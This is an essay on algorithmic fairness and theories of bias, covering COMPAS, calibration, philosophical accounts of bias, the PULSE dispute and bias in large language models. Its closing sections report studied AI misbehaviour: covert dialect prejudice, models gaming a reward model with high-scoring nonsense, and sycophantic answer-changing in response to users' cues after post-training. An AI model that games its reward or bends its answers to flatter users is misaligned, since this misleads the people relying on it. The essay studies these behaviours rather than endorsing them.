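The model doesn't apply to past conduct or to things people can't choose, such as an illness. It might apply to future offending, but only if defendants understand how the program works and take it into account.

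### Hedden's coins

If no program can meet all the measures, either every program is unfair or some of the measures are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the second view. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he tests eleven measures against a procedure he thinks is obviously fair.

In a thought experiment, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. One procedure uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other procedure could be expected to do better.

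Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
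| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The two rooms have equal base rates but differ in both error rates, in PPV and in the share of coins predicted to land heads. The average score of people whose coins land heads also differs, at about 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. The procedure fails ten of Hedden's eleven measures. It passes only calibration within groups, because a label of 0.75 means a 75 per cent chance of heads in either room.

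The differences arise because room A has clearer cases. A coin with a 12.5 per cent chance of heads is easier to predict than one with a 40 per cent chance, so the procedure makes fewer mistakes in room A. Hedden concludes that a measure can't be necessary for fairness if a perfectly fair procedure can fail it. Unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, but they don't by themselves make a program unfair.

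His positive case for calibration is more tentative. If the same score meant different risks in different groups, relying on it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness. In the earlier example, a program that gave everyone in group A a score of 50 and everyone in group B a score of 30 would be perfectly calibrated within groups. A court that detained everyone with a score above 40 would then lock up all of group A and nobody from group B.

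### People don't come with labels

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with three colleagues. They accept that his argument works for coins but doubt that it applies to most programs. Anyone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't do this with a defendant, so its program must predict what he will do from what other people did. Hertweck and her colleagues think this kind of prediction may carry extra moral requirements, possibly including equal error rates.

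The reply leaves that possibility open without establishing it. Hedden also gives a partial answer by repeating the argument with real behaviour. If the subjects of any well-calibrated program, say one that predicts who will repay a loan, were assigned to two rooms at random, the error rates could still differ between the rooms, but nobody would have been treated unfairly because of their room. Hedden admits that race and gender, unlike room membership, influence both how people behave and which features a program sees. Unequal error rates between races may therefore need an explanation that unequal rates between rooms don't.

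Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, goes after the one measure that Hedden kept. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them may not be calibrated for others. Suppose a program gives 200 people a score of 30 per cent, and these numbers go on to reoffend:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
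| 30 and over | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
| Total | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 200 |

The score is calibrated for men and for women, and for younger and for older people. But 40 per cent of the younger men reoffended, compared with only 20 per cent of the younger women. A judge therefore can't assume that a score of 30 means the same for a woman of 25 as for a man of 25.

Adding more groups to the test doesn't solve this, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. For any other program, someone could define a group made up only of the people it got wrong, and the scores would not be calibrated for that group. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many classes with different rates of an outcome, and it is unclear which rate to use for her.

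One could reply that calibration only has to hold for groups that matter morally, such as races and sexes, and not for an artificial group of people with wrong predictions. That seems reasonable, but it needs an argument, which statistics can't provide, about which groups matter and why. Hu also argues that the same problem affects other measures that compare groups, including error rates. Hedden's coins avoid this problem because each label gives the right chance for that coin, whatever other groups its owner belongs to.

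### What "biased" leaves out

After Northpointe's reply, the statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from the perspective of a defendant. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, so PPV and calibration are important. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know his chance of being flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate.

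*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests different measures for other uses. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further review, since the main danger is missing someone. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention decisions, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Smola and Smola think equal selection rates may matter most in hiring.

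Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* for keeping all the conflicting measures, because each reflects a view of fairness that some people hold, and dropping one leaves those people out. Reporting several measures would have shown readers of the COMPAS dispute that both sides' figures could be true, but Broward County would still have needed another way to decide which defendants to release.

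Simply calling COMPAS biased doesn't identify which fairness measure it failed, so Northpointe could deny the claim by pointing to one it passed. ProPublica found, more specifically, that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. That finding was much harder to deny by pointing to another measure. Northpointe could still argue that ProPublica's measure was the wrong one, but it would have to explain why defendants who did not reoffend should accept the difference.

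## What all biases might have in common

Danks and London define bias as "deviation from a standard", which covers cases as different as a bathroom scale that reads too heavy and a risk score with unequal error rates. Waters and Honenberger object that this definition is too wide, because any crime would count as a bias since it deviates from the law. So would a failed tryout, even for a team that takes only 2 per cent of the athletes who try out.

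The history of the word suggests that every bias might involve a pull in a consistent direction. In an extract from his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word's current uses to the English sport of lawn bowls. Players try to roll a ball close to a smaller one. Makers used to put lead in one side of each ball to make it curve, and this lopsidedness was the ball's bias. The lead always pulls the ball the same way, whereas a clumsy player may miss on either side of the target.

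### Kelly's norm-theoretic account

Kelly's *norm-theoretic account* describes bias as "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". A 2023 review of the book in the online journal Public Discourse illustrates this with a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court can fail because of faulty evidence or an honest mistake without being biased. But if a judge believes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty, her mistakes will follow a pattern, and she is biased.

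A *norm* is a standard for what someone ought to do or believe, and it is genuine if people really ought to follow it. If a segregated club tells its doorman to turn away Black visitors and he regularly lets them in, he systematically departs from the club's rule. But he isn't biased, because nobody ought to follow that rule.

The norms that apply to someone can depend on her role. A judge who is convinced before the trial that the defendant is guilty is biased, but a witness who is just as convinced because she saw him commit the crime is not.

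Kelly also thinks that people sometimes ought to be biased. In another example from Public Discourse, terrorists threaten to murder a referee's family unless he fixes a basketball final. Morality requires him to fix it to save his family, but his decisions will still be biased because they break the norm that referees should favor neither team.

### Why opponents accuse each other of bias

People accused of bias often reply that their accusers are the biased ones. Kelly explains why in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023). Suppose two admissions tutors, Ann and Ben, disagree about applicants from bad schools. Ann judges applicants by exam marks alone. Ben adds five marks for these applicants, because he thinks the same mark is a greater achievement at a bad school.

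Ben rates the applicants higher than Ann does every time, so he is biased in their favor by her standard, and she is biased against them by his. Each can sincerely accuse the other of bias, because each accusation follows from what the accuser thinks tutors ought to do.

The same reasoning helps explain the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others. If Ann examines her own decisions, she will compare them with her own standard and find that they meet it. Kelly concludes that people can't reliably detect their own biases by introspection, and he thinks this would be true of any possible creature.

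This doesn't make bias a matter of opinion, since only genuine norms count. If tutors really ought to allow for bad schools, Ann is biased and Ben may not be. But Kelly's definition doesn't settle whether tutors ought to do so. Likewise, in the COMPAS dispute, someone who accepts Kelly's account still has to work out which measure, if any, a fair program must meet.

### A coin, a mispronounced name and a burglar

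The norm-theoretic account seems too narrow to cover biased coins. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is biased, but nothing is wrong with it, and a stage magician may prefer it to a fair one.

The definition of bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm also seems too wide. Johnson gives the example of someone who always pronounces the logician Kurt Gödel's name as "girdle". He departs systematically from a genuine norm, but few people would call him biased. The objection about crime still applies too, because although a single theft may not be systematic, a professional burglar breaks the law every week, and few people would call that bias either.

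Kelly replies in part that he is offering what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an *explication*, which replaces a messy everyday concept with a clearer one that is more useful in a theory. He isn't trying to match every ordinary use of the word, so some mismatches are acceptable. But he also takes the mismatches seriously. He distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which implies criticism, from a non-pejorative sense, which doesn't, and looks for something both senses share.

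Kelly thinks biases have broken symmetry in common. The clearest cases, in his view, depart from a *symmetry standard*, a requirement to treat like cases alike. The coin breaks one by favoring one face over the other, and the judge breaks one by treating equally strong cases differently according to race.

This accounts for the burglar and the man who says "girdle" fairly well. As far as we know, the man treats no name worse than another. If he pronounced English names carefully and mangled all foreign ones, we might well call him biased. A burglar who enters any house with an open window commits a crime without being biased, but he would be biased against immigrants if he robbed only them.

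However, Kelly denies that everyone must always preserve symmetry by treating like cases alike. He argues from the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. If it insisted on treating the bales alike, it would never choose one and would starve. A donkey that always went left would have a harmless bias.

The standard "treat like cases alike" also depends on which cases count as alike. Two defendants can be alike in their risk scores or in whether they go on to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score often can't meet the standard in both senses at once, and the standard doesn't specify which sense a court should use.

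### Error, inequality and process

Waters and Honenberger apply Kelly's idea to AI. They define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard" and sort most AI biases into three types:

- *Error bias* is a systematic mismatch between a model and what it represents. The self-driving car from Pittsburgh has this bias as a model of driving in the whole United States.
- *Inequality bias* is a difference in how a system treats people or data from different groups, such as a higher false positive rate for Black defendants.
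- *Process bias* is a departure from an ideal way of reasoning. Waters and Honenberger describe a hotel concierge who knows that all practising doctors have medical licences. He notices that many of his guests have licences and concludes that they are practising doctors, but most are researchers at a pharmaceutical conference.

The types of bias can overlap. The concierge also has an error bias, because his bad inference gave him a false picture of his guests. In another example, a food charity's policy is to rank applications by need and then by distance from its stores, but it puts every application from certain places at the bottom. This is a process bias because the charity departs from its own policy, and an inequality bias because it treats equally needy people differently.

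Systems can also be too symmetrical. A financial questionnaire that asks American citizens about their green cards, which are residence permits for foreigners, treats citizens and foreigners the same when the difference matters. Waters and Honenberger therefore recommend that anyone who calls a system biased specify which symmetry it breaks and whether breaking it is desirable.

That is good advice, but their definition may be open to their own objection to Danks and London. They count a match between a model and the world as a symmetry. A match between a person's conduct and the law could then be one too, which would again make every crime a bias. The definition can exclude crimes only through the words "contextually relevant", so whether it avoids the objection depends on how people judge relevance.

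### The functional account and the light from above

Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony begin with *underdetermination*, the fact that any finite evidence fits more than one conclusion. The university's records, for example, fitted 16 different rules. On their *functional account*, a bias is whatever determines which conclusion is drawn when the evidence leaves more than one open. In Johnson's words, "bias exists anywhere induction does", where induction is any inference that goes beyond the evidence. Mitchell's inductive bias is the same idea applied to computers.

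Johnson illustrates the account with human vision. Suppose a page shows a grey disc that is pale at the top and dark at the bottom. Most people see a bump. But the same pattern of light could reach the eye in at least three ways:

- from a bump lit from above
- from a dent lit from below
- from a flat disc printed in uneven shades of grey.

All of these produce the same image on the retina, so the image can't determine which one is in front of the viewer. People see a bump because the visual system processes shading in a way that gives the right answer when light comes from above. That answer is wrong for the printed disc, which is flat.

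The assumption that light comes from above usually works because humans evolved under the sun. Johnson imagines deep-sea creatures whose light comes from cracks in the sea floor. Their visual systems would probably assume that light comes from below, so they would see a dent where we see a bump.

People can't discover this assumption by examining their own thoughts, and scientists learned about it only by studying vision. Johnson thinks social biases can be hidden in a similar way. She borrows the example of a chess player who plans every move consciously but is surprised when an opponent complains that she always tries to get her queen out early. The tendency is a pattern in the player's moves, and she may never have thought about it. Ms. O's decisions could follow such a pattern, even if nothing in her mind amounts to the belief that women are bad at mathematics.

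In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) gives examples from other kinds of learning. Children master the grammar of their language by about age four, though what they hear fits many possible grammars. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that they are born with knowledge that limits the grammars they consider. Antony also cites David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that people can't learn from experience that the future will resemble the past. Antony concludes that someone who managed to add nothing to the evidence would know less than the rest of us.

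### Antony's bias paradox

Antony's account is partly an answer to a problem in feminist philosophy. From the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that men's dominance of academic fields had distorted those fields' doctrines and methods. Some also attacked the ideal of objectivity, arguing that all human knowledge comes from a limited point of view. But if it is wrong to expect anyone to be impartial, it is hard to explain what is wrong with men being partial. Antony calls this the *bias paradox*.

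Antony's solution is to deny that bias is bad in itself. She thinks harmful biases are unobjectionable tendencies operating in bad surroundings. One such tendency is to assume that members of a kind share a hidden nature. Adults readily agree that "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. The tendency is usually harmless, and in this case it makes people careful around ticks. But when people regard a religious or ethnic group as alien, the same tendency can lead them to blame the whole group for what a few members did. Antony's example is the hostility of many white Americans towards Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

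Even true beliefs can do harm in an unjust society. Antony thinks most women probably do value family over career. But saying this to explain why a university has few female scientists implies that women are like this by nature, and it draws attention away from the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between the two. People who accept the explanation have less reason to change those conditions, so the statement remains true.

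Antony therefore wants to change the surroundings. She takes the same view of parental love. Children need parents who favor them over other people's children, but this becomes unfair when some families have no good school to choose. She would provide better schools for everyone instead of asking richer parents to care less about their own children.

Antony makes an exception for self-interest, a bad bias that her explanation doesn't cover. A tobacco company that pays for research into smoking wants a particular answer, and wanting something to be true doesn't help anyone find out whether it is. Her remedy is to involve people with different interests, so that no single interest controls the research.

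The explanation also does not easily account for why people in the same surroundings differ. Suppose Mr. T and a colleague have both spent twenty years watching women leave mathematics. He concludes that women lack the ability, while she notices that nobody would supervise them. Their surroundings may explain why his mistake was tempting, but not why only he made it.

Kelly also gives surroundings an important role, arguing in the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that a person can be biased because of her social environment even if her mind is working perfectly. The story of Buridan's ass shows another similarity between the two accounts. Johnson points out that the donkey's problem is one of underdetermination, because nothing about the bales settles which one to eat. A habit of going left would both break the symmetry and solve the problem.

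### The exchange in *Philosophical Studies*

In 2025 the journal *Philosophical Studies* published three commentaries on Kelly's book and his replies. Johnson argues in her commentary, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, that the functional account gives a more comprehensive understanding of bias than Kelly's. In her earlier article, she pointed out that vision scientists speak of good biases, such as the assumption about light, that don't seem to break any genuine norm.

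The functional account handles good biases easily, but it has difficulty with the biases of coins and bathroom scales. A coin draws no conclusions, so its bias can't be an answer to underdetermination. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kilos too heavy doesn't choose among hypotheses about anyone's weight either. Antony does call the coin biased, but in a looser dictionary sense, in which a bias is any bent or tendency.

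Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), argues that many of the clearest cases of bias don't involve underdetermination either. Kelly had raised this worry with Johnson before, and her earlier article discusses it using the example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Suppose ten careful studies find that a drug doesn't work, one careless study finds that it does, and the drug's inventor believes the careless one. His bias doesn't seem to settle an open question, because the evidence clearly favors one answer and he ignores it.

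Johnson suggests that a defender of the functional account could appeal to the origins of such biases. The inventor's tendency may have evolved from abilities that helped people deal with underdetermination, even if there is none to resolve in this case. She admits that the problems these biases evolved to solve are hard to identify.

A defender could also point out that, strictly speaking, no number of studies proves that a drug is useless, so the inventor and a sensible doctor who trusts the ten studies both go beyond the evidence. But then both would be biased in the functional sense, and most people who call the inventor biased mean something that isn't true of the doctor.

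Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly distinguished the pejorative sense from the non-pejorative one to defend his account against counterexamples, and Berker argues that the distinction doesn't protect it from them. In his reply, Kelly gives his view of what non-pejorative biases are and rejects Berker's suggestion that everyone who uses the word without meaning to evaluate anything is misusing it.

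Researchers do use the word that way. *Adaptive Biases in the Wild*, which introduces a journal's special issue, defines a bias as a systematic deviation from a norm or standard and adds that such deviations can be negative, neutral or positive. Berker could reply that specialists have given the word a technical meaning, as physicists did with "work", and that their usage is weak evidence of what the word ordinarily means.

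The neutral uses of "bias" in psychology may also be less neutral than they look. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *good bias*, notes that to identify a bias, researchers must assume a standard that human judgment fails to meet. They may later decide that people were right to ignore the standard. If a cook leaves the salt out of a recipe because she is cooking for a patient with high blood pressure, she has a good reason, and it would be odd to call her biased.

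### Mr. T, Ms. O and MatGPT

Suppose Mary has exceptional mathematics grades. On Kelly's account, Mr. T is biased because he disregards this evidence or fails to respect her as an applicant, and because he would do the same to other women. Ms. O breaks the same norms. The account also helps explain why Ms. O would sincerely deny being biased, since she compares herself with her egalitarian principles and sees no conflict.

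MatGPT is a harder case, because a program can't respect or disrespect anyone. When it underestimated women's success, it broke a norm of accuracy. When its forecasts were accurate because senior mathematicians held women back, it was biased on Kelly's account only if another norm applies to it, such as one against passing on an earlier injustice. Johnson thinks philosophers still need to work out which norms apply to artificial systems.

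The functional account explains how three such different evaluators can share a bias. Knowing that Mary is a woman isn't enough to tell whether she will make a good mathematician. All three evaluators still get from that fact to the same conclusion, Mr. T through a belief, Ms. O through an association and MatGPT through a measure of similarity.

It also explains why a remedy may work for one of them and fail for the others. Johnson expects reasoning and argument to work against biases that rest on beliefs about a group's nature, and exposure to counterexamples to work against biases in perception. Mr. T might therefore need a good argument, while Ms. O might need to meet more female mathematicians, if her association works more like perception. Neither remedy would change MatGPT, whose developers would have to change its data or how it uses the data. A person can also have the same bias as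 both a belief and an association, so an argument might remove Mr. T's belief but leave him with an association like Ms. O's.

Suppose another evaluator admits Mary because of her grades. Good grades don't guarantee a good mathematician, so he too goes beyond the evidence, and on the functional account he is biased towards applicants with high marks. A department that wants to remove Mr. T and keep this evaluator needs a further theory of which biases are bad. Johnson accepts this and thinks Kelly's norms could help supply one. The department would still have to decide which norms are genuine, and the case of Dr. R, who looked only at test scores, shows how hard that can be. He followed his evidence and treated equal scores equally, but his method may still have been biased against women.

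## The argument that every system that learns from data inherits bias

On the functional account, even the evaluator who admits Mary for her good grades is biased. Critics of learned decisions often argue for something more worrying, that whatever learns from an unjust world takes on the injustice. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system that learns from data relies on regularities in those data.
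2. Data about people record unjust conditions and partial judgments.
3. Whatever learns regularities reproduces them.
4. So every system that learns from data is biased.
5. People also learn their judgment from data.
6. So people are biased in the same sense.

We can accept premise 1, because MatGPT could not score Mary without some pattern in its records. Premise 2 is often true. The Austrian employment records reflected unjust conditions, and the New York bail records contained partial judgments. But premise 2 covers only data about people, so it cannot support line 4's claim about every system that learns. A program that predicts tides from past tides also learns from data, and injustice does not affect tides. At best, line 4 is true of systems that learn from data about people.

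### Three meanings of "biased"

A bigger problem is that the meaning of "biased" changes during the argument. It can mean that a system has assumptions, that its data record injustice, or that it treats people unfairly.

If "biased" means "having assumptions" throughout the argument, lines 4 and 6 are both true, because Mitchell's counting argument shows that no learner can predict unseen cases without assumptions. But on this reading the tide program is as biased as MatGPT, and premises 2 and 3 make no difference to the conclusion. "Inherits" is also the wrong word, since Mitchell defined these assumptions as what a learner adds to the cases it learns from.

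If "biased" means "learned from records of injustice", line 4 is true of the Austrian model and many others. It would also be true of a program trained on old bail decisions to find judges who discriminate, even though that program might treat nobody unfairly.

People who use the argument usually want the third meaning, because unfair treatment gives someone a reason to object. If "biased" means "treats people unfairly" throughout, the argument needs an extra premise and can only be about one system at a time:

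1. This system bases decisions about people on regularities in its data.
2. Some of those regularities come from injustice or partial judgment.
3. The system's decisions still follow them after training.
4. Following them in these decisions treats people unfairly.
5. So this system treats people unfairly.

The conclusion now follows, but somebody has to check the premises for each system. The Austrian model may have met the first three. Whether it met the fourth depended on how the employment service used the scores, and giving the most help to people with the lowest scores might have been fair. The same argument applies to a person, and somebody has to check the same premises.

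### Copying, exaggerating and reversing a pattern

Under premise 3, learning is a kind of copying. Computer scientists test this by comparing a trained model with its data, and they call an increase in bias *bias amplification*. *DPA* (2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 67 per cent of the pictures labelled "cooking" show women. If a model linked women with cooking 90 per cent of the time, the amplification would be 23 percentage points.

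A model can exaggerate a pattern in its data simply because it is trained to be accurate. Suppose 67 per cent of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and some of the pictures are too dark to show the cook's sex. If the model labels every dark picture "woman", it will be right about 67 per cent of the time. If it labels a random 67 per cent of them "woman" and the rest "man", it will be right only about 56 per cent of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). The more accurate policy labels all of these cooks as women, although only about 67 per cent are.

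*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that this measure doesn't depend on any view of what is fair. A model that repeats the 67 per cent exactly has no amplification, though someone might still object to it.

Training can also weaken a pattern. In the earlier university example, the failure rates were 30 per cent for students who worked long hours, 10 per cent for the rest and 14 per cent overall. A penalty on large parameters that moved both groups' estimates halfway to the overall rate would give 22 and 12 per cent, halving the gap. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical theory of how such penalties interact with model size and the imbalance between groups.

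Training can also reverse a pattern, as Rambachan and Roth proved for police searches. So premise 3 should be only that a learner often reproduces the regularities in its data, sometimes strengthening or weakening them.

### LeCun, Gebru and the picture of Obama

Someone could accept all this and still think that unfairness begins in the data. That view became the subject of an angry public dispute in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry portrait into a sharp one. When a user gave it a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an image of a white man.

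Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

According to The Gradient, which collected the exchange, LeCun then said he had not meant that data were the only cause of bias. He listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people use it. But he still thought data were the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features, whereas people used to design them by hand. He suggested showing a network each category equally often during training. Another researcher pointed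 out that this is also a choice about the algorithm.

Much of the quarrel was about how LeCun argued. Critics thought he was lecturing an expert on her own subject, while his defenders thought he was arguing in good faith. By the end of the month, he had announced that he was leaving Twitter (Synced, 2020).

Some evidence supports LeCun's account of PULSE. Its creators also blamed the data, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after they trained it on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 per cent. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ran a cleaner test with animals. When 80 per cent of the training pictures were dogs, PULSE turned 80 per cent of cats into dogs and 2 per cent of dogs into cats. When 80 per cent were cats, it turned 98 per cent of dogs into cats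 and 1 per cent of cats into dogs. This is roughly what one would expect from LeCun's remark about Senegal.

But the method mattered too. PULSE gave cats far less than their 20 per cent share. At the first pair of error rates, it would turn 80 dogs and 20 cats into about 94 dogs and 6 cats. On the same lopsided data, another method, *posterior sampling*, turned roughly as many dogs into cats as cats into dogs.

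Suppose, for example, that we blur pictures of 80 dogs and 20 cats, and that 24 of the dogs and 12 of the cats then look like cats, while the other 56 dogs and 8 cats look like dogs. Even among the catlike pictures, dogs outnumber cats two to one, so a program designed to be right as often as possible will draw a dog every time. Posterior sampling instead picks at random according to the odds, so it draws a cat for a third of the catlike pictures and an eighth of the doglike ones.

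| | Always draw the likelier animal | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cats in the 100 finished pictures | 0 | 20 |
| Cats drawn as dogs | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Dogs drawn as cats | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 30 |

Posterior sampling keeps the cats' share at 20 per cent but makes more mistakes. A cat is still much more likely than a dog to come out as the wrong animal. Jalal and colleagues prove that if one group is a majority and blurring can confuse it with others, no method can both preserve every group's share and give all groups the same error rate.

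So LeCun seems to have been right that the faces in the data explain why PULSE erred towards white people. But new data may not have been the only remedy, and Gebru may still have been right to object. Her complaint was also about the people who build such systems and what they choose to check, which an experiment on cats and dogs can't settle.

### Hooker on model design

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, gives a practical reason to consider the model as well as the data. To repair a dataset, developers need to know which characteristics are causing trouble, and they need labels for those characteristics and for every proxy. They rarely have that knowledge or those labels for millions of pictures or documents, but they can still change the model.

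One of her examples is compression, which makes a model small enough to run on a phone, for instance by deleting some of its connections. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) found that compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused many errors on a small set of unusual cases. Suppose a model classifies 90 per cent of 10,000 faces correctly, including 90 per cent of the 200 faces that belong to a rare group. If compression cuts its accuracy on those 200 to 50 per cent and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls only to 89.2 per cent. A developer who checks only overall accuracy may think the compressed model is nearly as good as the original.

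Techniques that protect privacy can have a similar effect. Hooker cites a study in which these techniques reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English. The length of training also matters, because networks tend to learn rare features late. A developer who stops early to save money may stop before the network has learned them.

In these examples the harm falls on groups that are rare in the data, so LeCun could reply that balanced data would prevent much of it. Hooker doesn't deny this, but she thinks that harm results from data and design together, and that calling it a data problem lets model designers leave it to someone else.

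### Stinson and the end of the alphabet

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos claimed that algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias" because a formula such as *y* = *ax* + *b* contains nothing about race or sex. Gelman replied on his blog, in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made*, that if *x* is biased, *ax* + *b* will be too. For example, if one group's test scores are 5 points too low and *a* is 2, the formula's results for that group will be 10 points too low.

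On Gelman's account, the fault could still lie entirely in *x*. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that algorithms, meaning sets of rules for particular tasks, can themselves be biased. Her simplest example involves no learning. In the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

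Surnames can be a proxy feature for ethnicity. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. But sorting people alphabetically isn't unfair in every task. She once supervised an exam in a hall for students with surnames at the end of the alphabet, and nearly all of those whose names began with Z were Asian. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the sorting didn't disadvantage them.

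The school boards' list of names was accurate, so the unfairness didn't come from errors in the data. A lottery would have left just as many pupils waiting, but every pupil would have had the same chance of having to wait. Ordering pupils alphabetically involves no learning, so this case doesn't refute the claim that systems that learn from data inherit bias. But it shows that a rule can treat a group unfairly without inheriting a pattern from past decisions.

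Stinson also discusses *k-means*, a standard method for sorting cases into clusters, which places the centres of the clusters to keep the total distance to them small. Suppose a council uses this aim to place two clinics along a road. Five hundred people live at kilometre 0, another 500 at kilometre 10, and 20 at kilometre 40. If the clinics are at 0 and 10, only the 20 have to travel, and the total distance is 600 kilometres. If one clinic is at 40 and the other at 5, the 20 have no journey, but the total rises to 5,000 kilometres. The method picks the first plan. Some people would defend that choice, but anyone who thinks it unfair has to blame the aim, because the data on where people live are correct.

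Stinson's example of A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, is less clear. When the exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, a model adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever got the top grade, the model could not give it to anyone there. Stinson thinks the data were not the problem, since they covered every school. But rich and poor schools may have had different results because of earlier injustice, which would make this partly historical bias, even though the designers still chose to tie students' grades to their school's record.

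She recommends treating where the bias is in a system and who is to blame for it as separate questions. In Toronto the bias was in the sorting rule, and it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen the result.

### Resnik on large language models

*Large language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias is unavoidable given how developers now build these models.

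He doesn't rely on the ambiguity of the word. Bias in the sense of a prior leaning is everywhere, he says, and often useful. It becomes harmful when a program uses information that it ought not to use, so he proposes comparing the program's outputs with those it would give without that information. (His formula takes the inverse of the difference, which would make a program that ignored the information infinitely biased. This is presumably a slip.)

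His main example is three statements about American nurses:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- A nurse on duty will probably be in blue.
- A nurse at a formal event will probably be in a dress.

The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and nobody minds if a program uses it. The third also happens to be true, but it would be wrong for a party guest to assume that a woman in a dress is a nurse and the man in a suit beside her is not. A language model learns all three the same way, from the words that occur near "nurse". Resnik concludes that it has no basis for treating them differently.

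One objection is that people also write about which assumptions are offensive. A model that predicts text well has to learn that many people call it sexist to assume a nurse is a woman. Resnik accepts that models can describe the difference between offensive assumptions and others, but doubts that their answers reveal how they work inside. He cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans favorably when asked about them directly, yet showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American English. This is a good reason to distrust a model's account of itself, but it doesn't show that the distinction is missing from its inner workings, and Resnik admits he has no proof.

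He was also surprised by how hard it was to find systematic studies of real-world harm caused by language models. Nearly all the evidence of bias came from laboratory tests, though he thinks evidence of possible harm is enough to justify more caution.

### What post-training changes

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and inoffensive before releasing it. This is called *post-training*. In the best-known method, people rate or rank the model's answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

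Resnik thinks this can't solve the problem. It replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a few raters, whom the developers choose and instruct. Developers also have to limit how far the model moves from what it learned at first, because otherwise it may produce nonsense that scores well. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else.

Some later work supports him. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after post-training and concluded that the model's partisan structure was still intact. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally and Smerdon (2026) tested how models judged the writers of tweets that meant the same thing in standard and African American English. Extra training narrowed the gap on some traits when the models were given one tweet at a time, but did not do so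 consistently when they were given both together.

Post-training can also add biases. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences less well for African American English than for mainstream white English, and often gave it lower scores. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers because of a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion. Four of the five models did so at most 4 per cent as often before post-training as after it, so they had evidently learned little of this habit from predicting text.

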